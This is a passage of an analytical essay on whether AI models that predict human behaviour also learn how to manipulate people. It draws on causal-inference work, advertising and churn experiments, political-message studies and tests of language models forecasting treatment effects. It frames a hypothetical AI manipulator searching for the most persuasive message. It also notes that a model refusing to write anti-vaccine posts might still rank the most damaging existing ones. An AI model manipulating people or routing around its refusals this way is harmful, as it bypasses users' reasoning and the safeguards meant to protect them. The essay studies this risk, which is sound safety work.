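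In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. The observer wants to know which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. On a scale from −1 to +1, where positive numbers favour the second treatment, the AI's preference could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8. Because that range includes both negative and positive values, the observer still cannot tell which treatment the AI would choose. If the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong, the range widens to between −0.55 and +0.88. Watching the AI in several settings can narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the AI's past behaviour does not rule out any choice.

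A system that watches people is in the observer's position, but it also has to deal with people often not choosing what they expect to work best. A manipulator wants to put someone in a situation they would not otherwise be in. The less often similar people have been in that situation, the less the person's past behaviour reveals about how they will respond.

### What a transcript records

Conversation looks like a favourable case for adjustment, because the writer's mood, motives and salary can affect the reader's reply only through the message. Confounding can therefore arise in two ways. The writer may have chosen the words because of something he knew about the reader, or something in their shared situation, such as a deadline or a piece of news, may have influenced both the message and the reply.

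Let H stand for everything that influenced both the message M and the response R. Then

P(R | H, do(M)) = P(R | H, M)

If a system takes all of H as input and forecasts replies accurately, its forecasts also give the effects of messages wherever the overlap condition holds. The system needs no theory of causes. If the transcript contains all of H, a model that predicts what comes next from the conversation so far already adjusts for H. This is the case that best supports premise 2, that an accurate model of people contains knowledge of how they would respond to the system's outputs.

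*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for questions such as whether polite complaints get faster responses. The official who answers a complaint reacts to its text, so adjusting for the rest of the text can be enough to estimate the effect of politeness. The proof assumes that nothing outside the text confounds the result, that readers see politeness where writers intended it, and that polite and impolite complaints both occur with otherwise similar content.

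A transcript comes closest to containing H when the writer and reader are strangers who have met only in writing, because the writer probably learned what he knows about the reader from the thread. It leaves out much more when a wife writes to her husband, or a salesman writes to a customer whose file he has open. The phone call the night before the dinner invitation is a small example of what a transcript can miss. If a log omits what the writer knew, a phrase can look persuasive when he used it only on people who were nearly persuaded already.

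ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, is close to the favourable case. People post an opinion with their reasons, strangers argue against it, and the poster awards a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes their view. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 18,000 of these discussions to look for patterns, and another 2,263 for testing. They paired each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one that used similar words against the same post, so both had faced the same person, opinion and stated reasons. Using only the overlap in wording between a reply and the original post, a model picked the winner in 65.1 per cent of new pairs, compared with 59.6 per cent for a baseline.

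Other patterns in the data would make bad advice. A challenger who had replied five times in a back-and-forth with the poster had almost no chance of a delta. Stopping after four replies might not have helped him, since a long exchange may just be a sign that the poster is not going to yield. Successful replies also shared more words with the original post, apparently because they were longer. When Tan and colleagues cut both replies in a pair to the same length, the successful one shared fewer words with the post. They say they do not claim a causal explanation for any of their findings.

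Even when a comparison holds the reader fixed, the rest of the reply can confound the effect of any one feature. Successful replies contained more links, even at equal length, but people who supply links may also have better arguments, and adding a link to a weak reply might achieve nothing. Copying a winning reply word for word and sending it to a similar person in a similar situation would avoid this problem. It remains for anyone who has to write a new message, because the only evidence about that message comes from the features it shares with old ones.

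*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes what an analyst needs to estimate how texts affect readers. Every text is unique, so the analyst needs a rule that reduces each one to a few features, such as whether a politician's biography mentions military service. Texts with the same features must then get the same response on average. If the rule records only military service, a biography that also mentions a dishonourable discharge would break this condition. Every combination of features must also have some chance of occurring. If flattery and deadlines both appear in the archive but never in the same message, the archive contains no direct evidence of their combined effect.

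Accounting for more of a text reduces confounding but makes overlap harder to achieve, because fewer texts with the feature under study have comparable texts without it. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) finds that a poor summary of the rest of a text biases the estimated effect of the feature. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) describes the opposite danger, in which the summary includes the feature itself. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether positive reviews sell products, and compares "I loved this book" with "I hated this movie". She has to allow for the difference between books and films. If she does so with a summary of the whole review, the summary also contains "loved" and "hated", and no positive review has a comparable negative one.

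They prove a limit on how many comparable cases can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate any program could achieve when guessing from the summary whether a review is positive. For any margin α below one half, the share of reviews whose chance of being positive lies between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. If the best program is wrong about 1 review in 100, at most 10 per cent of reviews have a chance of being positive between 0.1 and 0.9. As a remedy, they blank out the words that define the feature before making the summary, which works best when a list of words can define the feature.

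Conversation has the same tension. As a system takes more of H into account, it can better guess which message the writer sent, but fewer cases remain in which a writer in the same position sent something else. If skilled persuaders always choose the right words for each person, it is hard to learn from their records what other words would have done.

ChangeMyView also provides little evidence about manipulation in particular. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that a delta captures only a change of mind that the poster acknowledges, in a forum whose moderators encourage good-faith discussion. People are unlikely to award a delta when someone has changed their mind by bypassing their reasoning.

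### Advertising records against experiments

Advertising gives researchers a rare chance to compare estimates from adjustment with the results of randomised trials. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 large randomised trials on Facebook from 2019 and 2020. With several outcomes per trial, such as page views or purchases, the study had 1,673 comparisons, based on about 7.9 billion records, each covering one user in one trial.

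In each trial, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, whose members might see the advertisement, and a control group, whose members never did. Comparing the groups gives the true effect. The researchers then ignored the control group, as if no experiment had taken place. They compared the people in the test group who had seen the advertisement, 77 per cent in the median trial, with those who had not, and adjusted for the differences between them.

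The researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to do what the advertiser wanted. They used two methods, both with deep neural networks. Matching compared users who had a similar chance of seeing the advertisement. Double machine learning also predicted what each user would do and corrected for errors that flexible prediction can introduce.

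The table gives the median lift, which is the extra activity the advertisement caused, as a percentage of what the people who saw it would have done without it.

| Outcome | Randomised trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

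In a typical individual comparison, the double machine learning estimate was off from the true lift by 115 percentage points for the early steps, 103 for the middle steps and 57 for the final steps. About three-quarters of the method's estimates differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain.

About four times in five, adjustment was more accurate than a plain comparison of people who had and had not seen the advertisement. Double machine learning removed at least half of the error in more than half of the cases. Adjustment was also better at recognising the strongest campaigns than these overall figures suggest. For final steps, the tenth of trials with the largest effects had a median true lift of 147 per cent and a median estimate of 168 per cent. In the next tenth, the figures were 60 and 63 per cent. Individual estimates still varied widely in both groups, and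 among the weaker campaigns the estimates bore little relation to the true order. Even so, a manipulator who needs only a rough idea of what works very well could get some use from records this poor.

Overlap was probably not the main difficulty, because chance plays a large part in who sees an advertisement. A user may have no signal, for example, or stop scrolling too early. Gordon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing confounders and call it more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". An automatic auction decides which advertisement each user sees, partly from predictions of who will respond. Facebook did not keep everything that went into each auction, so a larger network trained on the same logs would lack the same information.

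These results should not be applied directly to conversation, because a thread between strangers may preserve most of the information the writer used, whereas Facebook's logs did not preserve most of what the auction used. They are more relevant to a chatbot company that stores its users' chats but not the private circumstances that led them to write. The results also show that a dataset can contain thousands of facts about each person and still lack the important one.

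### Searching for the most effective message

The trials tested advertisements that companies had already shown to millions of people. A manipulator has a harder task because it wants the message that works best, which people may have rarely or never sent. The records would then contain few or no examples of it. A system can still guess from similar messages, but the guess depends on its assumptions about which similarities matter.

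Searching many messages for the most effective one also tends to overstate the winner's effect. Suppose a system compares 100 messages, each of which raises signing by 2 percentage points. For each message, it has records of 400 people who got it and 400 comparable people who did not, and about half of each group signed. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 3.5 points of the truth. The highest of 100 such estimates is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winning message will appear to raise signing by about 11 points. If the system compares 10,000 messages, the winner will appear to raise it by nearly 16.

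The search still helps if some messages really are better than others. If the true effects average 2 points with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner among 100 messages has a true effect of about 2.7 points on average, but its estimated effect will still be about 11 points.

This problem is worse when some messages are rarely sent. Suppose again that every message truly raises signing by 2 points, but for each of ten of the 100 messages, the system has records of only 25 people who got it and 25 who did not. The standard error for those ten is about 14 points. The highest-scoring of them will appear to raise signing by about 24 points, and the highest-scoring of the 90 common messages by about 11. A system that picks the message with the highest score will therefore usually pick one of the ten it has the least evidence about.

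More records of each message would reduce these errors, but they would not remove confounding. Searching for the highest score favours messages whose scores are inflated by confounding as well as those inflated by chance. The friendly note, for example, scores well because it goes to dinner guests who have already accepted.

Egami and colleagues recommend dividing the data in two. An analyst searches freely in one part, settles on a choice, and estimates its effect once in the other. Luck in the first part does not carry over to the second, so the search no longer inflates the estimate. Splitting the data does not remove confounding, because both parts have the same confounders, and it cannot give an estimate for a message that appears in neither part.

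## Evidence from targeted offers and professional persuaders

A phone company can often forecast which customers are about to leave, because it has years of records of customers leaving. If it never tried to stop them, those records include nobody who got a last-minute discount, so overlap fails and no adjustment can reveal what a discount would do. The company could use either of two rules to choose whom to contact. *Targeting by risk* means contacting the people most likely to leave, lapse or refuse. *Targeting by treatment effect* means contacting the people whose behaviour would change most if contacted. Comparing the two rules shows how much a good forecast of behaviour helps in knowing how to change it.

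Suppose the company has four groups of 100 customers and can afford 200 calls.

| Group | Leave if not called | Leave if called | Departures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry about their bills | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Hardly use the service | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| Shopping around | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Content | 5 | 2 | 3 |

If the company calls nobody, 130 customers leave. If it targets by risk, it calls the first two groups, and 133 leave. Its risk forecasts are exactly right, but the calls prompt some customers to leave by reminding them that they are paying for a service they hardly use. If it targets by effect, it calls the last two groups, and 112 leave.

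The risk of leaving does limit how much a call can help. Calls can keep at most 5 of the 100 contented customers, because only 5 were going to leave. Forecasts alone can therefore rule out large gains from low-risk customers, but they do not show which high-risk customers could be persuaded to stay.

### Customers about to leave

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used two field experiments to test the common practice of targeting customers by their risk of leaving. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal notices. In the other, a wireless company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. In both, the recipients were chosen at random. Ascarza then used customers' histories to estimate how strongly different kinds of customers responded.

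Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, explains that the comparison between the two rules was a simulation on the data from both experiments. Random assignment makes this possible because, among the customers a rule would have chosen, some got the offer by chance and some did not. An analyst can therefore compare how many in each group left.

Targeting customers by the effect an offer would have on them, rather than by their risk of leaving, lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers at highest risk made more of them leave. Both results come from the summary by the committee that later gave the paper an award, in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* reports two other field experiments in which campaigns also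 earned more when they ranked customers by the difference an offer would make.

*In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the customers most at risk of leaving can be poor targets because they may be so fed up with the company that nothing would keep them. Contact can also backfire with customers who stay out of habit, by prompting them to think about whether they want the service. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a large field experiment in which recommending a cheaper plan drove customers away. Over the next three months, 10 per cent of the customers who got a recommendation left, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

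Targeting by risk may also do badly because the forecasts are weak. In a contest between forecasting models that Ascarza and colleagues describe, about 2 per cent of all customers left. Among the 10 per cent of customers forecast as most likely to leave, about 4 per cent did, so about 96 per cent of these supposedly risky customers would have stayed anyway. The marketing studies therefore don't clearly show what an excellent forecaster could achieve.

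Contacting customers at high risk of leaving can persuade some of them to stay. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecommunications company listed customers who were likely to leave and randomly chose some of them for a phone call. This lowered the share who left by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent, though calls to other customers might have kept more customers. Ascarza and colleagues recommend looking for people who are both likely to leave and likely to change their minds.

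### Reminders to renew student aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the rules using experiments on more than 53,000 community college students in New York. The students had to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year, preferably by the end of June. In 2017, a random half of 25,167 students got a series of texts and emails on top of the college's usual messages. One text mentioned that many people renew in 30 minutes or less, and another warned that students who did not renew would probably pay more for college.

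The researchers' partners designed the messages partly to trigger loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. That makes the messages closer to manipulation than a discount is, although renewing was in the students' interest. The messages raised the share of students who applied on time from 37 to 43 per cent in 2017. In a second experiment in 2018, the share rose from 38 to 50 per cent.

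Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if only half of the students could get reminders. Choosing them at random would have achieved half of the total gain. The other rules did better or worse than this:

| Students who get reminders | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated directly | 68% |
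| Those with the largest effects, calculated from forecasts | About 75% |

Targeting by risk was worse than choosing at random. It would have raised on-time applications from 36.5 to about 38.5 per cent, while targeting by directly estimated effects would have raised them to 41.2 per cent. The students least likely to apply were probably also the hardest to persuade with a text message. Students who had dropped out, for example, responded less to the reminders.

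The most successful rule nevertheless relied heavily on forecasts. It started with each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder and assumed that

P(apply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α − βt))

Here α comes from the student's forecast, t is 1 if the student gets reminders and 0 otherwise, and β is the same for everyone, so reminders multiply every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor is 1.3, a student with a 5 per cent chance moves to 6.4 per cent, one with a 50 per cent chance to 56.5 per cent, and one with a 95 per cent chance to 96.1 per cent. The best targets are therefore students with a middling chance of applying, because reminders raise their chance the most.

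This simple formula did better than estimating effects directly because individual effects are very hard to measure. Each student either got the reminders or did not, so nobody can observe what difference they made to that student. Even with 25,000 students, the estimated effects for small groups were noisy. Forecasting who would apply without a reminder was much easier.

These results are more favourable to premise 2 than the marketing studies are. When the push is small, the ranking of students hardly depends on the size of β, so someone who guessed the formula could have picked good targets from passive records alone. Even simply reminding the students *most* likely to apply worked well. But reminding those who seemed to need it most was at least as plausible beforehand, and Athey and colleagues needed the experiment to find out which guess was right. The formula would also fail for the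 phone company in the example, because it cannot represent a call that keeps some customers and drives others away.

### Political professionals

The experiments on customers and students tested who should get a given message, but political consultants more often have to choose the message itself. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested how well consultants can do this, using 172 messages on 21 issues.

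The messages came from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). One argued for legal cannabis by citing a poll in which 66 per cent of Americans supported it. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions. They used the resulting 67,215 observations to estimate each message's effect. Separately, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted how persuasive the messages would be.

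Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue helped, even though 91 per cent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reports from an interview with Broockman that the practitioners also disagreed with one another. This suggests they were not all following the same mistaken rule of thumb.

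The study suggests that a career in persuasion teaches people little about which written messages work. The earlier argument about passive data may explain why. A consultant sees how an election turned out after her message ran, but never sees how it would have turned out without it. The study did not measure how well the practitioners forecast behaviour in general, so it does not show that someone can forecast behaviour very well and still not know what persuades people.

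Campaigns can find out more by running experiments. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that campaigns had commissioned from the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people took part. They watched either one of 617 video advertisements, all from the Democratic side, or an unrelated public service video, such as a warning about texting while driving, and then answered questions about the candidates. The data included every Swayable experiment of this kind, so campaigns could not leave out their failures.

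The average advertisement raised support for its candidate by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, and in 2020 by 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in other races. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation of the effects was about half the average effect, so advertisements were commonly 50 per cent more or less effective than average.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether features such as a negative tone, an emotional appeal or a Republican speaker could predict which advertisements worked. In one of 39 opportunities, they found a feature that predicted success consistently across elections. In 2020, "pushier" advertisements made viewers more favourable towards the candidate in both the presidential and the other races, but they did not consistently win more votes. This finding is uncertain because the research assistants who rated the advertisements often disagreed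 about how pushy they were.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign to estimate the value of testing advertisements. They assumed that untested advertising costs $200 for each vote gained, that a new advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that testing costs $2.50 per participant. A campaign with $1 million would gain 5,000 votes without testing and another 1,581 if it tested advertisements and ran the best one. With $5 million, it would gain 25,000 votes without testing and another 15,197 with testing. In these simulations, campaigns did best when they spent about 10 to 13 per cent of their media budgets on experiments.

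These extra votes are estimates from a simulation, not counts from a real campaign. The simulation assumes that if one advertisement outperforms another by 50 per cent in an online survey, it will also do so on television, and Hewitt and colleagues knew of no test of this assumption. They did find that when other researchers retested policy advertisements after six months, those that had done better the first time tended to do better again. An experiment's results may therefore stay useful throughout a campaign, even if general rules about persuasion do not carry over from one election to the next.

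### Small differences and live reactions

The professionals may have done badly because all 172 messages had nearly the same effect, in which case nobody could have ranked them well. The measurements were also imprecise, with fewer than 400 observations per message (67,215 in total). Unless the scoring corrected for this, even someone who knew every message's true effect would have received a less than perfect score.

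Some research on health messages supports this objection. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants rated several messages about COVID-19 as more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers tested four of them in experiments. All four made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did, but none was consistently more effective than the standard message.

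Experts do sometimes predict better than the public. *Politicizing mask-wearing* asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the effects. Seven messages on one subject are a much narrower test than 172 on 21 issues, but the study is a reason not to assume that the political result always holds. People's failures also don't set a limit for language models, which are trained on far more text than any consultant has read.

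If messages differ little in how well they persuade, a manipulator loses little by choosing badly among them. An accurate model of the audience then doesn't help much either, because no message is much better than the others, at least among the kinds that campaigns already write. Small differences can still matter to someone who reaches millions of people, as the simulated Senate campaign shows.

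Knowing an individual's personality may add even less. Stafford reanalysed data from a study that matched political advertisements to viewers' personalities. Viewers differed greatly in how persuasive they found the advertisements overall, and some advertisements were clearly more persuasive than others. Matching an advertisement to a viewer's personality made a much smaller difference than either. This counts against the idea that a model that can describe what someone is like can therefore predict which appeal will work best on them, though a personality type is a far cruder description than a long private conversation could provide.

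Ranking written messages is also a different skill from persuading someone in conversation. A canvasser who hears an objection can drop that argument and try another. She might be very good at this and still rank written messages no better than chance, because in conversation she does not need to know in advance which argument will work. Broockman and colleagues asked practitioners about effects on the public, whereas a con artist may spend weeks getting to know one victim.

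None of these experiments measured that kind of skill, so they cannot rule it out. But even if it exists, that would not show that an accurate model of people already contains the knowledge needed to manipulate them. The canvasser gets part of that knowledge during the conversation, by saying something and seeing how the person responds. She also has to know what a hesitation means and what to try next, and she may have learned this from hundreds of earlier conversations in which she chose what to say.

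## Whether larger models trained on text close the gap

If the canvasser wrote a manual about her work, it would include part of what she learned from those conversations, and a language model could train on it without talking to anybody. The manual is passive data for the model, but it describes what happened when somebody else chose what to say. Human writing contains many such descriptions, so a larger model that trains on more of them might learn a good deal about influencing people without ever having tried to do so.

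### How text differs from a table of behaviour

No number of further records of the same kind would reveal the effect of the message in World A. Suppose instead that a volunteer adds one sentence to the file, reporting that she tossed a coin to decide whether each of the next 10,000 people got the message, and that 65 per cent of those who got it signed, against 50 per cent of the others. Anyone who reads that sentence learns that the effect is about +0.15.

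Training on text rewards a model for learning from the volunteer's sentence. A model can better predict the number after "the share who signed rose by" if it has learned roughly how much effect such messages have. It still learns only observational predictions, of the form P(next word | words so far), but some of the words describe interventions. An observational prediction about documents can therefore be an interventional prediction about people, if the documents are accurate. This does not contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the causal information comes from the people who ran the trial and wrote about it.

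Most writing about influence is less useful than the volunteer's sentence. Sales manuals, advice columns and diary entries about failed apologies record real attempts, but usually without a comparison case. A woman who writes that her brother stopped drinking after she threatened to leave cannot know whether he would have stopped anyway. Some advice also comes from people who, like the political practitioners, are poor judges of what works.

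In training text, true statements about causes seem to outnumber false ones on well-known matters, such as whether smoking causes cancer. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) reports that correct causal relations appeared on average 12 times as often as incorrect ones in two large collections of such text. This is less reassuring for questions such as which appeal would sway a hesitant voter, where common belief may be wrong and careful trials are few.

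Researchers disagree about what a model gains from such text. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting causal facts from its training text. Even if they are right, recited facts can be enough to swindle someone. The training text describes false deadlines, flattery and advance-fee fraud, and a model can repeat any of these tactics. Such a model would fail only where nobody had written down anything similar.

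Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that models do more than repeat their training text. A model is trained on the same words in a huge range of contexts, and can learn which changes affect what follows. Pietsch compares this to a scientist varying one circumstance at a time in an experiment.

The comparison with an experiment is limited because writers, rather than a scientist, decided what varied in the text, and they had their own reasons. Variety helps only if those reasons appear somewhere in the text. It would not reveal the phone call that led to a dinner invitation if the text never mentioned the call.

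The best test of how much existing models have learned about interventions is to have them forecast experiments whose results cannot have appeared in their training data.

### Simulating the participants of survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published a test of this kind in *Nature* in 2026, using 70 survey experiments from the United States. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. In a typical survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and then ask everyone the same questions.

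The team gave GPT-4 a profile of an imaginary American, including age, education and party, along with the message and the question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many profiles, then forecast the message's effect by subtracting the average answer in one condition from the average in another.

These forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot simply have remembered the results. Steve Bickley of QUT notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. The model and the human forecasters must therefore have made partly different mistakes.

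GPT-4 overstated the effects by a factor of about two. The German newspaper taz reports in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* that people who forecast experiments also tend to overstate them. This might not matter to a manipulator choosing among messages, because doubling every forecast doesn't change how the messages rank, but it would matter more to someone deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost.

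The team also tested predictions on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions side by side, with 606 effects in all. The correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies are closer to a manipulator's problem, which is to pick the best of many messages with the same purpose. A forecaster can do well across 70 unrelated experiments partly by knowing that some opinions are easier to shift than others, but that knowledge does not help to rank 20 messages about the same opinion.

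Even a mediocre ranking is useful, though. Suppose that 100 messages raise signing by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a model's forecasts have a correlation of r with the true effects. If the forecasts and the true effects both follow a bell curve, the message with the highest forecast will have a true effect of about 2 + 2.5r points on average. That is 3 points if r is 0.4, 4 points if r is 0.8, and 4.5 points if the forecasts are perfect. In the earlier example of a search through records, a system with data on 800 people per message found a message that raised signing by only 2.7 points. A model with a correlation of 0.4 would do better without any records of these messages.

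Ashokkumar and colleagues tested one harmful use by having GPT-4 identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone find the most damaging ones in an existing set. Using a model this way is the search program from premise 3, and the model has some of the knowledge that premise 2 attributes to it.

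### Forecasting trials from their plans

Economists often register a plan for a trial before they run it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to six language models and asked them to predict the size of each effect directly, without simulating participants. The models could not search the web, and Vivalt used only papers whose results became public after the models' training data ended. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials. For example, the models had to predict how much a pricing experiment would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something.

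To compare such different outcomes, Vivalt converted the effects into standard deviations (SD). If pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is half a point. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2026, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 SD. Predicting that every effect in a paper would equal the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 SD.

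The mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was as follows for the same 862 questions:

| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Astra's error is 47 per cent lower than that of always predicting zero. Some of the remaining error arises because trials measure effects imprecisely. For the 538 questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error was 62 per cent lower than that of always predicting zero.

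Newer models have improved, but unevenly. The error fell by 29 per cent from GPT-5.1 to Astra, and most of that drop came by GPT-5.5. Astra's error is only 6 to 9 per cent below those of the other four models. A gap of that size may be chance, because Claude Fable 5's error changed by 8 per cent when Vivalt asked it a larger set of questions twice in identical wording. GPT-5.1 also had the oldest training data and a tighter limit on how much it could write while reasoning, so its larger error need not be due to size alone.

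The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For every model except GPT-5.1, the range contained between 75 and 83 per cent of the results, and wider ranges went with larger errors. A search for the most effective message tends to pick messages whose forecasts are wildly wrong, so it would help to discount forecasts with wide ranges.

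This is the clearest evidence that step (c) of the objection fails for models trained on human writing. In the trials, researchers set X from outside, and the models forecast the consequences much better than simple guesses did. Nobody had to run an experiment on the intervention for the models first. This ability probably doesn't come only from passive text, since developers also train such models on human ratings and practice tasks.

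The result supports only limited conclusions. Of more than 14,000 questions that could be drawn from the plans, only 1,459 had a closely matching result and passed the screening, and Vivalt warns that well-documented trials may be the easiest to forecast. Models tended to do better on trials with longer plans. The trials also cover a range of economic interventions, such as pricing schemes and a ban on phones in schools, so forecasting them tests knowledge of how people respond to prices and rules at least as much as knowledge of what persuades them.

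### Realistic answers, wrong effects

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether a model that imitates people's answers well also correctly estimates the effects of interventions. They used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received either no intervention or one of 11, such as being told the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, through a task in which participants could plant up to eight trees.

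Li and Ji had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulate every participant from a profile, and compared the models' predictions with those of two simple regressions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points and the regressions' by 23 to 24, so the models' error was 1.07 times the regressions'. For average treatment effects, the regressions were off by about 4.4 points and the models by about 9, or 2.10 times as much.

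The regressions learned from participants' real answers, so it is not surprising that they predicted effects better than the models did. It matters more that someone who checked only how well the simulated people matched the real ones would have thought the models nearly as good as the regressions.

Before an experiment, a developer has no true effects to check against, so it is natural to pick the prompt that produces the most realistic answers. For all three models, that prompt contained the answers of six similar participants, and it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt had the model reason from a person's values to their sense of obligation and then to their behaviour. It reduced the error in eight of nine combinations but did not consistently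 make the answers more realistic.

Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to weaken or reverse their persuasive force. GPT-4o-mini's forecasts of belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but its forecasts of tree planting changed in no consistent direction. The model seems to have inferred what people would do from what they would say. The correlation between belief and action was 0.39 among the simulated participants but only 0.11 among the real ones.

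A good forecast of people's answers came with a poor forecast of what would change them, which is an example of the gap between premise 1 and premise 2. Li and Ji found the same weak relation in two further experiments with 20,785 participants.

### Why the studies disagree

Vivalt's models are far more capable than those Li and Ji used, which is probably part of the explanation. It cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 is also an old model and ranked effects well.

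The results also depend on how the researchers scored the forecasts. Suppose that three messages have true effects of 2, 4 and 6 points and a model forecasts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but the average error is 4 points, the same as if the model had forecast no effect for any message. Ashokkumar and colleagues emphasise correlations, which this kind of exaggeration doesn't affect, whereas Li and Ji measure absolute errors, which it increases. The same model could therefore score well in one study and badly in the other.

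Simulating people is also a different task from forecasting an effect, and more capable models are not always better at it. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had several models simulate the participants in published experiments. They measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, had an average error of 0.80. Three stronger models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had errors between 1.25 and 3.90.

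The stronger models did worse because their simulated participants were too alike. If real people in two conditions average 4.0 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. A model that gets both averages right but gives its participants a standard deviation of only 0.1 will produce a d of 3. Ye and colleagues blame the training that turns language models into helpful chatbots, which favours typical answers. Vivalt's method avoids the problem because the models forecast the effect in its original units, which Vivalt then divided by a standard deviation measured in people.

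Li and Ji measured effects in points, so a lack of spread does not explain their result. The largest errors in their study came from tree planting, which suggests that the kind of outcome matters. Survey experiments like those in the *Nature* study mostly record what people say, and models have a great deal of text about that. Behaviour depends more on habits and practical constraints that people rarely write down. But some of Vivalt's trials measured purchases and other behaviour, so a strong model that forecasts effects directly can at least sometimes predict effects on behaviour.

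A better comparison would have one strong model both simulate the participants in a set of experiments and forecast the effects directly, with attitudes and behaviour scored separately. Without that comparison, the most plausible reading is that strong models predict effects more accurately when they forecast them directly than when they simulate participants. If so, a manipulator could ask for the forecast and avoid the weaknesses of the simulation.

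### Training on past experiments

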